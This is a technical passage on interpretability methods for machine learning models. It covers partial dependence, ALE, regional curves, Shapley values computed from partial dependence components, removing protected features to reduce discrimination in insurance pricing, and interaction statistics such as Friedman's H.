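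These results do not support a general rule of replacing partial dependence with ALE when inputs are correlated. Apley's simulation shows that ALE can be much better in a severe case, but the averages over 13 datasets suggest that such cases may not be typical. Advice to replace partial dependence is still common. For example, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence only for independent inputs. It also states that partial dependence assumes independence, although the definition does not require it.

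However, these averages exclude the magic_telescope dataset, which Selbæk and Hammer left out because the partial dependence curves of its support vector machine reproduced the model far worse than a constant would. Its result would have dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure they warn about in their theory. Whether to trust a particular plot therefore depends on the risk of a rare, severe failure as well as on the average.

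They also estimate that leaving the curves unweighted reduces R² by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of real data. This estimate matches the synthetic designs with correlation 0.3, but not their real datasets, where refitting raises the average R² for partial dependence by about 15%.

### The control for smoothing

Averaging SHAP values in bins could give SHAP an unfair advantage, because the average within a bin is a conditional average and can pick up information about dependence that partial dependence misses. To check this, Selbæk and Hammer put the model's own predictions through the same binning, without any explanation method. Each of the resulting curves includes the effects of correlated inputs, which a plain sum would count many times, so they refitted the curves. The result was 0.781, below partial dependence, ALE and SHAP for all four types of model, although the difference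 from ALE was not statistically significant.

The control shows that binning alone does not produce SHAP's score, but it does not show that binning contributes nothing. Take f = x1·x2 with Gaussian inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The version of SHAP that averages absent inputs over their own distribution gives x1 the contribution ½·(x1·x2 − ρ). Averaging this over the cases with x1 = v gives

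(ρ/2)·(v² − 1)

which is also the ALE curve. The partial dependence curve is flat. Here the binned SHAP curve follows the real population more closely because of the conditional averaging, and extrapolation plays no part. ALE has the same advantage in this example without sharing SHAP's lead on real data, so this cannot be the full explanation.

### Why the additive share stops being a limit

The additive share R²_add measures how well the partial dependence curves add up to f. When the inputs are independent, it is an upper bound on how well any sum of one-input curves can match f. This isn't guaranteed when the inputs are dependent. For x1·x2, for example, the main effects of the generalised functional ANOVA added up to something closer to f than the partial dependence curves did.

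On the real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that 48% of the scores for the other methods exceeded the supposed limit. The additive share can also be negative. It still measures how well these particular curves describe the model, but a low value no longer proves that the model has strong interactions, because the sum of the curves may fit the model poorly even when interactions are weak.

### When the model will meet unusual inputs

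Some critics give no weight to predictions far from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour there "extrapolation, not interpretation". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason, that the model will probably not encounter similar inputs in use.

A model can be used on combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. A lender might start serving a new region where income and age are related differently, or a policy might change one input and leave the others as they are. Data-entry errors also create strange combinations. The model will return a prediction in all these cases, so its behaviour there matters to anyone checking whether it is safe. An implausible bend in a partial dependence curve may then be a useful warning about f, even if it isn't reliable evidence about the outcome.

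The reply justifies examining such predictions, but not necessarily averaging them this way. Partial dependence combines each value v with every row of the current data, and the unusual cases that arrive later may be quite different from these combinations. If we can anticipate those cases, it is better to evaluate f on them directly. ICE curves also help because they show which rows produce the strange predictions.

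### The refitting gain as a check

The refitting gain is a useful check on partial dependence plots because it requires only one least-squares fit and no estimate of the joint distribution. Once the gain is calibrated for the type of model, a large value on new data is a good reason to distrust the sum of the curves. But the gain does not measure the strength of the dependence, since a correlation of 0.85 produced gains from 3.9% to 59%.

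A large gain from refitting does not prove that extrapolation caused it. For example, let f = x1² + x1·x2, with Gaussian inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The partial dependence curve of x1 is x1², and that of x2 is flat. But the average of f among cases with a given x1 is 1.5·x1², so the best weight on the first curve is 1.5. Refitting raises R² from 0.762 to 0.857, a relative gain of 12.5%, even though f is an exact formula and so every evaluation is correct.

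Finding no gain is even less informative, as the forest with two kinds of training case showed. Looking for extrapolation itself would require counting the evaluations that fall where there are few cases, or refitting the model several times to see whether the curves change. Refitting would reveal a neural network's unstable curves, but not an error that a forest repeats in every fit.

### Splitting the cases into regions

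Another remedy is to divide the cases into regions and draw separate curves in each, as Grömping does with groups based on a correlated input. Julia Herbinger and colleagues developed ways of choosing the regions automatically. Their REPID method (2022) splits the cases so that the ICE curves within each region have similar shapes, and GADGET (2024) extends the idea to other kinds of effect curve. Both methods mainly address interactions, whereas Molnar and colleagues (2023) use transformation trees to find regions in which the inputs are less dependent on each other.

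GRANITE, which Herbinger and colleagues published in January 2026, covers both aims. The user chooses two explanation methods that disagree, and the algorithm repeatedly splits the data by the value of one input to minimize the disagreement within the resulting regions. To reduce the effect of dependence, the user can compare partial dependence with the conditional mean curve. Partial dependence may need little extrapolation in regions where the two are close.

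In a model of bicycle rentals, the two curves for temperature and humidity differ most at low and high values. Splitting the data by hour and temperature makes them almost coincide. Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained on test data for three types of model. One level of splits left 36–37% of it, two levels left 15–18%, and three levels, with at most eight regions, left 11–16%. When they compared ICE curves with partial dependence instead, to reduce interactions, three levels left 3–4%.

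These figures measure agreement between two summaries of the same model. They do not show that the regional curves are closer to the true effects, and the two curves could agree in a region because errors cancel. A simulation with known true effects, like Apley's, would test accuracy more directly. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, published in 2020, noted that nobody had thoroughly compared the remedies for extrapolation. Selbæk and Hammer's study helps fill this gap, but it does not include regional curves.

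Regions work best when the dependence or the effect changes abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth changes may require too many regions to interpret. Apley's simulation, in which the two inputs have a correlation of about 0.97, is such a case. Splitting the range of x1 into eight equal parts would reduce the correlation within a typical part to about 0.45, but each curve would cover only an eighth of the range. With still narrower parts, the rise of each regional partial dependence curve becomes the average local change that ALE computes for that interval.

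## Shapley values and feature removal from partial dependence components

A partial dependence curve describes an input's effect across a population. Shapley values are the most common way to measure how much each input contributed to a single prediction, such as the one behind a rejected loan application. They are simple sums of the partial dependence components m_u, which makes them faster to compute and shows what information they can obscure. The same components can also be used to remove a protected feature, such as gender, from a model after training.

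### Dividing a payout among players

Lloyd Shapley proposed the values in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. Let val(u) be the amount that the group u could earn without the other players, with val = 0 for the empty group. If the players join one at a time, each adds something to the payout, but how much depends on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

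φ_j = sum of w(u)·[val(u with j) − val(u)] over all sets u that exclude j

w(u) = |u|!·(d − |u| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of players, and w(u) is the share of orders in which exactly the players in u join before j.

The Shapley values add up to the payout of the full group. Players who add the same amounts to every group have equal values, and a player who never adds anything has a value of zero. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two games. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, which is why people often call the values fair. But the theorem takes val as given, and there are several reasonable choices of val for a fitted model.

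### The payout as a partial dependence function

To explain the prediction for a case x, we treat the inputs as players and need a payout for each group of known inputs. The interventional Shapley value fills in the absent inputs from their own joint distribution:

val(u) = E_P[f(x_u, W)] − E_P[f(X)] = PD_u(x_u) − PD_∅

where x_u contains the case's values for the inputs in u. The payout is therefore the partial dependence function at this case's values, minus the average prediction. An input that joins first adds the height of its partial dependence curve above the average prediction.

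In the earlier house-price example, model B predicts 380 for a large house in the centre, and its average prediction is 280. The partial dependence is 330 for large houses and 320 for houses in the centre.

| Order | Size adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 330 − 280 = 50 | 380 − 330 = 50 |
| Location first | 380 − 320 = 60 | 320 − 280 = 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 45 |

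The two values add up to 100, the difference between this house and the average.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, list two other common ways to handle absent inputs. One replaces them with fixed reference values, and the other uses the case counts stored in a decision tree, as Friedman's traversal does. Conditional averaging is another option, but it can give an unused input a nonzero Shapley value. In the earlier example of f = x2, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, it gives x1 a value of 0.25·x1, while the interventional value is zero.

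### Equal shares of every component

The components m_t for all sets t inside u, including the empty set, add up to PD_u. Subtracting the average prediction removes the constant, so

val(u) = sum of m_t(x) over all non-empty sets t inside u

A component m_t enters this sum when the last of its inputs joins, and that input adds all of it. In a random order, each of the |t| inputs is equally likely to be last. Averaged over all orders, each of them therefore gets an equal share:

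φ_j = m_j + ½·(sum of pair interactions with j) + ⅓·(sum of three-way interactions with j) + … + (1/d)·(interaction of all d inputs)

For the large house in the centre, the main effects are 50 for size and 40 for location, and the interaction is 10. The formula gives 50 + 5 = 55 for size and 40 + 5 = 45 for location, as before.

Hiabu and colleagues prove the formula from Shapley's four properties instead. Game theorists have long known the general result, as Fumagalli and colleagues point out, and call the components Harsanyi dividends after a 1963 paper.

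The argument requires only that the components inside each set u add up to PD_u, and therefore to f when u is the full set. It does not use products of components or averages of a component over the data, so it requires neither orthogonality nor independence.

One can divide the components of any other decomposition equally too, and the shares will still add up to f minus the constant. *PDD-SHAP* proves that they are the Shapley values of a game in which each group's payout is the sum of its components. However, that is a different game unless the sums equal the partial dependence functions. In the earlier example f = x1·x2·x3 with all correlations 0.5, the ANOVA components g_u give each input a third of the product. The m_u give x1 the value

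x1·x2·x3/3 + x1/6 − (x2 + x3)/12

At the point (2, 1, 1), the g_u give each input a value of 0.67, while the interventional values are 0.83 for x1 and 0.58 for each of the other inputs.

If f is additive, only the main effects remain, and φ_j = PD_j − PD_∅. Plotting the Shapley values of x_j against x_j then gives the partial dependence curve minus the constant PD_∅. If f has interactions, cases with the same x_j can have different Shapley values. In Hiabu and colleagues' bicycle rental model, the Shapley values for a given hour vary widely. Plotting the components separately shows which interactions cause the spread.

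### When the shares cancel

Hiabu and colleagues use their example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with a correlation of 0.3, to show what a single number can hide. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effects are 0.4 and −1.3, and the interaction is −0.8. The Shapley values are

φ_1 = 0.4 + ½·(−0.8) = 0

φ_2 = −1.3 + ½·(−0.8) = −1.7

They add up to −1.7, which is the prediction of −1.1 minus the average of 0.6.

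With x2 fixed at −0.7, the model is −0.7 − 0.4·x1, so raising x1 from 1 to 2 would lower the prediction by 0.4. This case is unusual, since the partial dependence curve of x1 rises by 1 per unit. Someone who sees only the zero would miss both facts and might conclude that x1 does not matter for this case.

The zero is correct as an average over the two orders, because x1 adds 0.4 if it joins first and −0.4 if it joins last. It also depends on the population. The general formula is

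φ_1 = x1 + x1·x2 − ρ

so for the same model and the same case, the value would be 0.3 if the inputs were uncorrelated and −0.3 if their correlation were 0.6.

The cancellation is larger than 0.4 against −0.4 when each term is measured from its population average. The main effect of x1 averages −0.6 and x1's share of the interaction averages +0.6, so for this case the main effect contributes +1 and the interaction share contributes −1.

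Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that plotting φ_1 for all cases would reveal the effect of x1, but the person who receives the explanation for this one case would still see a zero. Their solution is to provide the components along with the Shapley values.

A model's owner can also make a Shapley value small on purpose. Interventional Shapley values, like partial dependence curves, can change when f changes only at input combinations that never occur. Hiabu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Dylan Slack and others used this to hide the importance of protected features.

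### The PDD-SHAP algorithm

Computing Shapley values directly from the definition takes 2^d partial dependence values for every case. Gevaert and Saeys designed *PDD-SHAP* in 2022 to avoid this by estimating the components once, as functions, and reusing them for every case. The user chooses a background sample of N rows and a maximum component order k.

1. Average the model's predictions over the sample to get the constant.
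2. For each input, compute the partial dependence at the N observed values and subtract the constant.
3. Fit a small model, such as a regression tree, that predicts these remainders from the input. This is the estimated main effect.
4. For each pair of inputs, compute the partial dependence at the N observed pairs of values. Subtract the constant and both fitted main effects, and fit a tree to the remainder.
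5. Continue in the same way with larger sets, up to k inputs.
6. To explain a case, evaluate the trees at its values and add up the shares: all of each main effect, half of each pair interaction, and so on.

With N = 100, each component takes 10,000 predictions from f. The last step takes none.

Gevaert and Saeys give two reasons for stopping at low-order components: interactions in real data mostly involve few inputs, and the Shapley formula divides each component by its number of inputs. The second reason is weak because the number of components grows faster than the divisor. With 20 inputs, each input belongs to 19 pairs and 171 triples, while the divisor rises only from 2 to 3.

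Dependence between inputs can also make the truncation harmful. In the example x1·x2·x3 with correlations of 0.5, stopping at pairs gives x1 the value −0.25·(x2 + x3), which does not depend on x1. The truncation drops the three-way component, which would cancel the slopes left over in the pair interactions.

On five datasets, Gevaert and Saeys compared the results for gradient boosting models with Shapley values from an established sampling method. With k = 2, R² between the two sets of values was close to 0.9 or higher for most datasets. For the abalone data, R² kept rising at higher orders, which suggests interactions among more than two inputs. The rankings of the inputs usually agreed better than the values themselves. The sampling method has errors of its own, so these figures measure agreement between two approximations.

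The table shows how long it took to explain 1,000 cases, including the time to train PDD-SHAP.

| Dataset | Three sampling methods | PDD-SHAP, k = 2 | PDD-SHAP, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 68, 89 and 239 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| German credit | 73, 112 and 1,125 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 371 seconds |
| Superconductors | 97, 308 and 2,141 seconds | 120 seconds | – |

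Nearly all of PDD-SHAP's time goes into training. With training included, it becomes faster than the fastest sampling method after about 24 explanations on the housing data and about 1,200 on the superconductor data. The superconductor dataset has 82 listed features, which form 3,321 pairs and 88,560 triples, so Gevaert and Saeys stopped at pairs.

Training also has to start again whenever the model changes. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which trains a network to produce Shapley values, acknowledges that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model. Companies that monitor a model or explain every decision to their customers do need that many.

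### Faster methods since 2022

The approximation is no longer necessary for tree models, because FastPD, the exact algorithm described earlier, also provides the Shapley values with almost no extra computation. Liu and colleagues timed it on a model with 20 trees and seven inputs, using 8,000 cases that also served as the background data. Brute force took 13,722 seconds, the standard exact version of TreeSHAP took 295 seconds, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds.

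Faster computation can also improve accuracy, because it allows larger background samples. According to Liu and colleagues, the popular Python package shap uses at most 100 background rows, and their simulations show that 100 can be too few. They suggest comparing the results for 100 rows with those for 200.

Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, introduced the logical conditions that Woodelf++ also uses. Suppose a prediction reaches a leaf worth 4 only if age has the case's own value and blood sugar has the value from a background row. If age joins first, it adds 4, and adding blood sugar then removes the 4. If blood sugar joins first, neither adds anything. Averaging over the two orders gives age 2 and blood sugar −2. A short formula gives the shares for any such condition, so Woodelf doesn't have to go through every group of inputs. With 3 million cases, 5 million background rows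 and 127 inputs, Woodelf took 162 seconds, or 16 seconds on a graphics processor, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes.

Its successor, Woodelf++, also returns the components. Wettenstein and colleagues computed the nonzero components of every order for every row of the fraud data in 275 seconds. A user can therefore see the components that cancel in a Shapley value, including those that involve more than two features.

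Other kinds of model need different methods. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for linear models and Gaussian processes, among others. If the model's structure is unknown, one can evaluate val for a limited number of groups and fit a simpler function to the results. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes versions of this approach that fit linear functions, polynomials, tree ensembles or Gaussian processes. Unlike PDD-SHAP, they fit a new function for each case.

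*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) makes the fitting easier by using only the odd part of val. Any payout function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when present and absent inputs are swapped, and an odd part, which changes sign. The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value, because what an input adds to one group cancels what it adds to the group of remaining inputs.

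### Removing a protected feature

Let A be a protected feature, such as gender, and let V be the set of all other inputs. Dropping every component that involves A leaves

sum of m_t(x) over all sets t inside V = PD_V(x_V) = E_P[f(x_V, A)]

This is the original model averaged over the distribution of A in the whole population. Hiabu and colleagues propose using it to reduce bias in a trained model.

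Removing A does not require computing the components. If A has two values, one can make a prediction with each value and take the weighted average of the two. The components are useful for finding which interactions involve A. Hiabu and colleagues know of no other decomposition in practical use that allows such removal. For a single protected feature, however, the ANOVA components g_u give the same result under any dependence, because only one input is averaged out. With two or more protected features, the results can differ.

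Leaving A out of the data and training a new model does not achieve the same thing. If f gives the true average outcome, the two approaches compare as follows:

A left out: sum of f(x_V, a)·(share of a among cases with these x_V) over all values a

averaged over A: sum of f(x_V, a)·(share of a in the population) over all values a

Leaving A out therefore produces a conditional average, in which the other inputs help predict A. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, call this indirect or proxy discrimination. They recommend averaging over A, as Pope and Sydnor did in 2011. In Lindholm and colleagues' invented example, an insurer sets prices from claim frequencies, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers.

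| | Women | Men | Gender left out | Averaged over gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Smoking adds 0.027 claims for women and less than 0.01 for men. When gender is left out, smoking appears to add 0.053, because most smokers are women and the estimate includes part of the effect of gender. Averaging over gender reduces the estimate to 0.016, between the figures for women and men.

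*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes proxy discrimination as omitted-variable bias, with the protected feature as the omitted variable. A 2023 draft regulation in Colorado uses a test based on the same idea. If adding the protected feature to the pricing model changes another variable's coefficient, the regulator treats the change as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

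Hiabu and colleagues tested the method on simulated salaries. Men worked an average of 40 hours a week and women 30. Everyone earned 1 unit per weekly hour, and men earned 20 more because of their sex. The median gap in predicted salary was 29.79 for the full model and remained 29.79 after retraining without sex, because hours predict sex so well. Dropping the components that involve sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units due to working hours. For the Adult census data on income, the gap was 0.13 for the full model, 0.07 after retraining and 0.05 after dropping the components.

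### The causal assumption

Hiabu and colleagues justify the method with a causal graph that has three arrows: from A to V, from A to the outcome, and from V to the outcome. In this graph A is the only common cause of V and the outcome, so averaging over A satisfies the back-door formula:

E[outcome | do(x_V = v)] = PD_V(v)

The averaged model then predicts what would happen if someone set the other inputs to v regardless of A. This removes the direct influence of A on the prediction and the indirect influence that comes from using V to guess A.

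But averaging over A does not remove differences in V that A causes. The gap of 10 units remains because men in the simulation work longer hours. Hiabu and colleagues consider this part of the gap fair. If women worked fewer hours because employers refused them full-time jobs, many people would consider it unfair, and averaging over A would still not remove it.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) uses a stricter definition for such cases. It treats some inputs, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home, as proxies for the protected feature. A prediction is free of proxy discrimination only if intervening on the proxy does not change the distribution of predictions. A model that uses language directly can fail this test even after averaging over ethnicity.

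The graph can also be wrong. Health may affect both working hours and pay, and if it is missing from the data, the averaged model no longer gives the causal effect of hours. An arrow may be reversed, since a dangerous occupation can cause a disability. Averaging over disability would then leave out part of the occupation's effect. Hiabu and colleagues accept that the true graph is usually unknown, and they do not know it for the Adult data. The drop from 0.13 to 0.05 therefore measures the change in the predictions, not how much discrimination the method removed.

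### Practical limits of removal

The model must have been trained with the protected feature A. Otherwise, every component that involves A is zero and there is nothing to drop, although the other inputs may already act as proxies for A. An insurer therefore has to collect data it must not use for pricing, which raises privacy concerns. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) partly solves this with a neural network that needs the protected feature for only some customers.

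If hours predicted sex perfectly, the data would contain no men with women's hours, and the averaged model would depend on extrapolation. The method would therefore be least reliable where proxy discrimination is strongest. The simulated result of 10.57 is encouraging, but the true salary formula in that test is a simple sum.

Averaging can also change the overall level of predictions. In the smoking example, the averaged frequencies give a total of 110.8 predicted claims, while the insurer has 112 to pay for. Lindholm and colleagues suggest corrections for this bias.

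Finally, the average prediction can still differ between groups. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give an example in which the expected claim is ½ + X + A. X is uniform between 0 and 1, A is 0 or 1, and the probability that A = 1 is X. Leaving A out gives the price ½ + 2X, in which half of the slope comes from X acting as a proxy for A. Averaging over A gives 1 + X, which reduces the gap between the two groups' average prices from 2/3 to 1/3. Closing the gap completely would require a different criterion, demographic parity, under which prices are independent of A.

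The same paper measures proxy discrimination by the distance between a price and the nearest price that avoids it. The squared distance divided by the price's variance is ¼ for the price ½ + 2X and zero for 1 + X. The paper also applies the method to real insurance data, with ethnicity as the protected feature, and finds substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group.

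## Measuring interactions and importance with partial dependence

A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, too many to plot and compare. Analysts therefore often compute one number for the strength of each pair's interaction and one for each input's importance. Several common versions of these numbers use partial dependence functions. When the inputs are independent, these versions are shares of variance from the functional ANOVA, but when the inputs are dependent, they can mean something quite different.

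### The H-statistic

Shift every partial dependence function so that it averages zero over the data. If f has no interaction between inputs j and k, the surface PD_jk is then the sum of the curves PD_j and PD_k. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measure the departure from this sum:

H²_jk = (average of [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]²) / (average of PD_jk²)

Both averages run over the rows of the data.

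When the inputs are independent, the centred curves are the main effects g_j and g_k, and the centred surface is g_j + g_k + g_jk, so the numerator of H² is Var(g_jk). The components are orthogonal, so the denominator is Var(g_j) + Var(g_k) + Var(g_jk), and H² is the interaction's share of the variance of the surface. For model B of the house prices, H² is 100/4,200, or 2.4%. Friedman and Popescu plot H, which is 0.15 here and makes the same interaction look stronger.

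They also define a statistic for one input's interactions with all the others:

H²_j = (average of [f − PD_j − PD_rest]²) / (average of f²)

Here f is centred too, and PD_rest is the partial dependence function of every input except j. With independent inputs, the numerator keeps only the components that contain j and at least one other input. H²_j is then input j's total Sobol′ share minus its main-effect share.

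### A high score for an additive surface

Let f = x1 + x1·x2·x3, where the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and all correlations 0.5. The partial dependence functions are

PD_12 = x1 + x1·x2·E[X3] = x1

PD_1 = x1 + x1·E[X2·X3] = 1.5·x1

PD_2 = E[X1] + x2·E[X1·X3] = 0.5·x2

The surface and the two curves already average zero. The surface is x1, which is additive and does not involve x2. But subtracting the two curves from it leaves −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, whose mean square is 0.25·(1 + 1 + 2·0.5) = 0.75. The mean square of the surface is 1, so H² = 0.75.

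Friedman and Popescu describe H² as the fraction of the surface's variance that the two curves do not capture. That is still literally true here, since 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 approximates x1 poorly, but it does not mean that three quarters of the surface is interaction.

This happens because PD_1 is no longer the average of PD_12 over x2, as it would be with independent inputs. Here that average is x1, but PD_1 is 1.5·x1. The average combines values of x2 and x3 drawn separately, while PD_1 takes both from the same row, so PD_1 includes part of the three-way interaction that is missing from PD_12.

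This failure is less serious than it may look, because x1 and x2 do interact in f, through the three-way term. The numerator of H² is the variance of the partial dependence component m_jk, which is zero unless f has an interaction that includes both j and k. A nonzero H² therefore means that f has such an interaction, though the size of H² may come from a correlation with a third input. A value of zero does not rule one out, since the same f has H² = 0 for x1 and x2 when the inputs are independent.

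### Values above one

If we replace the term x1 in the example with 0.5·x1, the numerator stays at 0.75 and the denominator falls to 0.25, so H² is 3, or 300%, which cannot be a share of variance.

The ratio can also exceed one with only two inputs. If f = x1·x2 − 0.4·x1² − 0.4·x2² and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the centred interaction is x1·x2 − 0.5, with variance 1.25. It largely cancels against the main effects, so f has a variance of only 0.45 and H² is about 2.8. With two inputs, H²_j has the same value.

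*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) is therefore wrong to describe the statistic as standardised between 0 and 1, but right that nobody knows which values count as high. Mayer (2025), in *Package {hstats}*, the manual of an R package for these statistics, warns that values above 1 can occur and attributes them to extrapolation. Extrapolation can cause them, but both examples use exact formulas, so dependence between the inputs is enough to produce them.

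### Which denominator to use

Even when inputs are independent, H² values are hard to compare across pairs because each pair has its own denominator. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where the inputs have means of 0 and variances of 1, H² is 1/3. Shrinking the first term to 0.1·x1 raises H² to 0.50, although the interaction has not changed.

*REPID* (2022) tests this with a linear model in which x2 interacts equally strongly with x1 and x3. When the main effect of x1 is reduced to a tenth, H is higher for x1 than for x3. When all main effects are that small and the interaction with x1 is twice as strong as the one with x3, H is about the same for both, because both ratios are close to 1. A correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2 makes H lower for x1 than for x3, because it increases the variance of the main effects in the denominator. REPID's own measure, which uses the spread of the ICE curves, ranks the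 partners correctly in all three tests.

Mayer recommends the unnormalised statistic, the square root of the numerator. It is in the units of the prediction, so an analyst can compare it across pairs. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) compares the two versions on a random forest fitted to simulated data. Both versions detected the true interaction. The normalised version also showed many strong interactions among pure-noise inputs, most of which disappeared in the unnormalised version.

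Dropping the denominator does not remove the effects of dependence. In the example with the additive surface, the unnormalised statistic is 0.87, while the surface has a standard deviation of 1. Inglis and colleagues also found a moderate false interaction between two correlated inputs, which they attribute to bias in the partial dependence curves. But m_jk is zero for any pair that does not interact in f, so the forest must contain this interaction, which is false only as a conclusion about the process that generated the data.

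### Interactions that the model invents

Friedman and Popescu anticipated this problem. If x2 is almost equal to x1, a model can replace the additive term x1² with x1·x2 and fit the data almost as well. For tree models, they suggest a bonus for splitting on an input that the path has already used. The analyst sets the bonus as high as possible without making the predictions worse.

Noise can also create interactions, so they compare each H with a reference distribution:

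1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Shuffle its residuals among the rows and add them to its predictions. This gives artificial outcomes whose true function has no interactions.
3. Refit the full model to these outcomes in the same way as before and compute H.
4. Repeat, and subtract the average of these values from the original H.

Friedman and Popescu tested their procedure for detecting interactions on 5,000 cases with 100 independent inputs, of which only eight affected the outcome. The true function had a three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3 and a pair interaction between x4 and x5. Using ten artificial datasets, the procedure correctly picked out these five inputs as the ones that interact. It then identified x2 and x3 as the inputs that interact with x1, and a version of the H statistic for triples confirmed the three-way interaction.

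Researchers still use the reference distribution. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), which analyses magnetic-field designs for fusion devices, treats values of H above this distribution as significant, but cautions that H can be misleading when inputs are very strongly correlated.

### Importance as the variance of a curve

A flat partial dependence curve suggests that an input matters little, so one can define importance as the curve's variance:

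importance of x_j = Var(PD_j)

In 2018, Brandon Greenwell and colleagues proposed measuring an input's importance by the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve. Alibi's *Partial Dependence Variance* derives that, for a linear model with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, this equals the absolute value of the input's coefficient divided by √12. For categorical inputs, Greenwell and colleagues use a quarter of the curve's range, which ignores how common each category is. If a yes/no input adds 10 to the prediction but is "yes" in only 1% of cases, this rule gives 2.5, while the curve's standard deviation over the population is about 1.

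With independent inputs, PD_j is g_j plus a constant, so the variance of the curve is the first-order Sobol′ variance, Var(g_j), which leaves out every interaction. A simulated example from Goldstein and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In it, x1 has a slope of 0.2, and x2 has a slope of +5 or −5 depending on x3. The table uses the example's formula, without the noise, as f.

| Input | Variance of the curve | Share of Var(f) | Total Sobol′ share |
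|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.013 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| x2 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |
| x3 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

The measure ranks the least important input first and gives the other two no importance at all.

hstats offers an alternative that includes interactions:

(average of [f − PD_rest]²) / (average of f²)

This importance measure differs from H²_j only in that it doesn't subtract PD_j. With independent inputs, f − PD_rest is the sum of all components that contain j, so the ratio is the total Sobol′ share in the last column. In a boosted tree model of Miami house prices, the measure ranked the inputs in the same order as permutation importance, which is how much the prediction error grows when an input's values are shuffled.

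When inputs are dependent, the variance of a partial dependence curve is not a share of the variance of the model's predictions on real data. For f = x1 + x2, where each input has variance 1, each curve has variance 1 whatever the correlation ρ. The curve variances add up to 2, but f has variance 2 + 2ρ. Their sum is two thirds of the model's variance at ρ = 0.5 and twice the model's variance at ρ = −0.5. As ρ approaches −1, the predictions hardly vary at all, but each input still has an importance of 1.

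Greenwell and colleagues also measure interactions by how much the spread of PD_jk along one input varies with the other input. This measure misses the interaction in an example from Alibi, where f is 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The spread along x2 is the same for positive and negative x1, so the measure is zero. If the inputs are independent and uniform, H² is 1 because both single-input curves are flat and all the variation in the surface comes from the interaction.

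### Hooker's test for dropping an interaction

In 2004 Giles Hooker proposed measuring an interaction by the accuracy lost in removing it from f. A function without any interaction between j and k is the sum of a function that omits x_j and a function that omits x_k. Under Q, every component that contains both inputs is orthogonal to all such functions. The best approximation to f therefore drops exactly these components, and the loss is

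sum of Var_Q(g_t) over all sets t that contain j and k

The four-corner test for interactions can also measure their size, because it lets one compute the loss for a pair of inputs without finding any component. One draws two independent values for each of the two inputs, evaluates f at the four combinations with the other inputs fixed, and takes the alternating sum. The loss is a quarter of the mean square of this sum.

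For f = x1 + x1·x2·x3 with independent standard Gaussian inputs, removing the interaction between x1 and x2 loses half of the variance of f, but H² for that pair is zero. H² is computed from a surface averaged over the other inputs, so it misses interactions that cancel in the average. Hooker's loss includes them.

The loss for a set can't exceed the loss for any smaller set inside it, so if the loss for a pair is close to zero, so is the loss for every larger set that contains the pair. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) credit Hooker with this observation in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. It shortens the search for interactions. Hooker's test formula, which they reuse, has ten inputs and 11 interacting pairs. In only 5 of the 120 triples do all three pairs interact, and only one group of four remains to be tested.

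The test's main weakness is that Q includes combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. Sorokina and colleagues object that methods based on a fitted function can report spurious interactions where data are scarce. They instead train a second model that cannot combine the two inputs and compare its error on new data with that of an unrestricted model. They count an increase in error of more than three standard deviations as an interaction. This tests whether the data support an interaction rather than whether a particular f contains one, but correlation between inputs can make it miss an interaction. If a third input closely follows x_k, the restricted model can use that input instead without losing accuracy, so they remove redundant inputs first.

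### Function trees

Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, returned to partial dependence with a model built for finding interactions. Each node of the tree holds a function of one input. Multiplying the functions on the path from a node to the root gives one term, and the prediction is the sum of the terms. Partial dependence is then easy to compute by keeping the factors in each term that involve the chosen inputs and replacing the product of the other factors with its average.

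Friedman computes the components m_u, centred, for sets of up to four inputs, and defines the strength of an effect as

(standard deviation of the component) / (standard deviation of f)

All effects share this denominator, so their strengths are comparable. But the numerator for a pair is still the same as in the H-statistic. In the earlier example with the additive surface, f has a variance of 6.5, so the pair x1 and x2 would have a strength of √(0.75/6.5) = 0.34.

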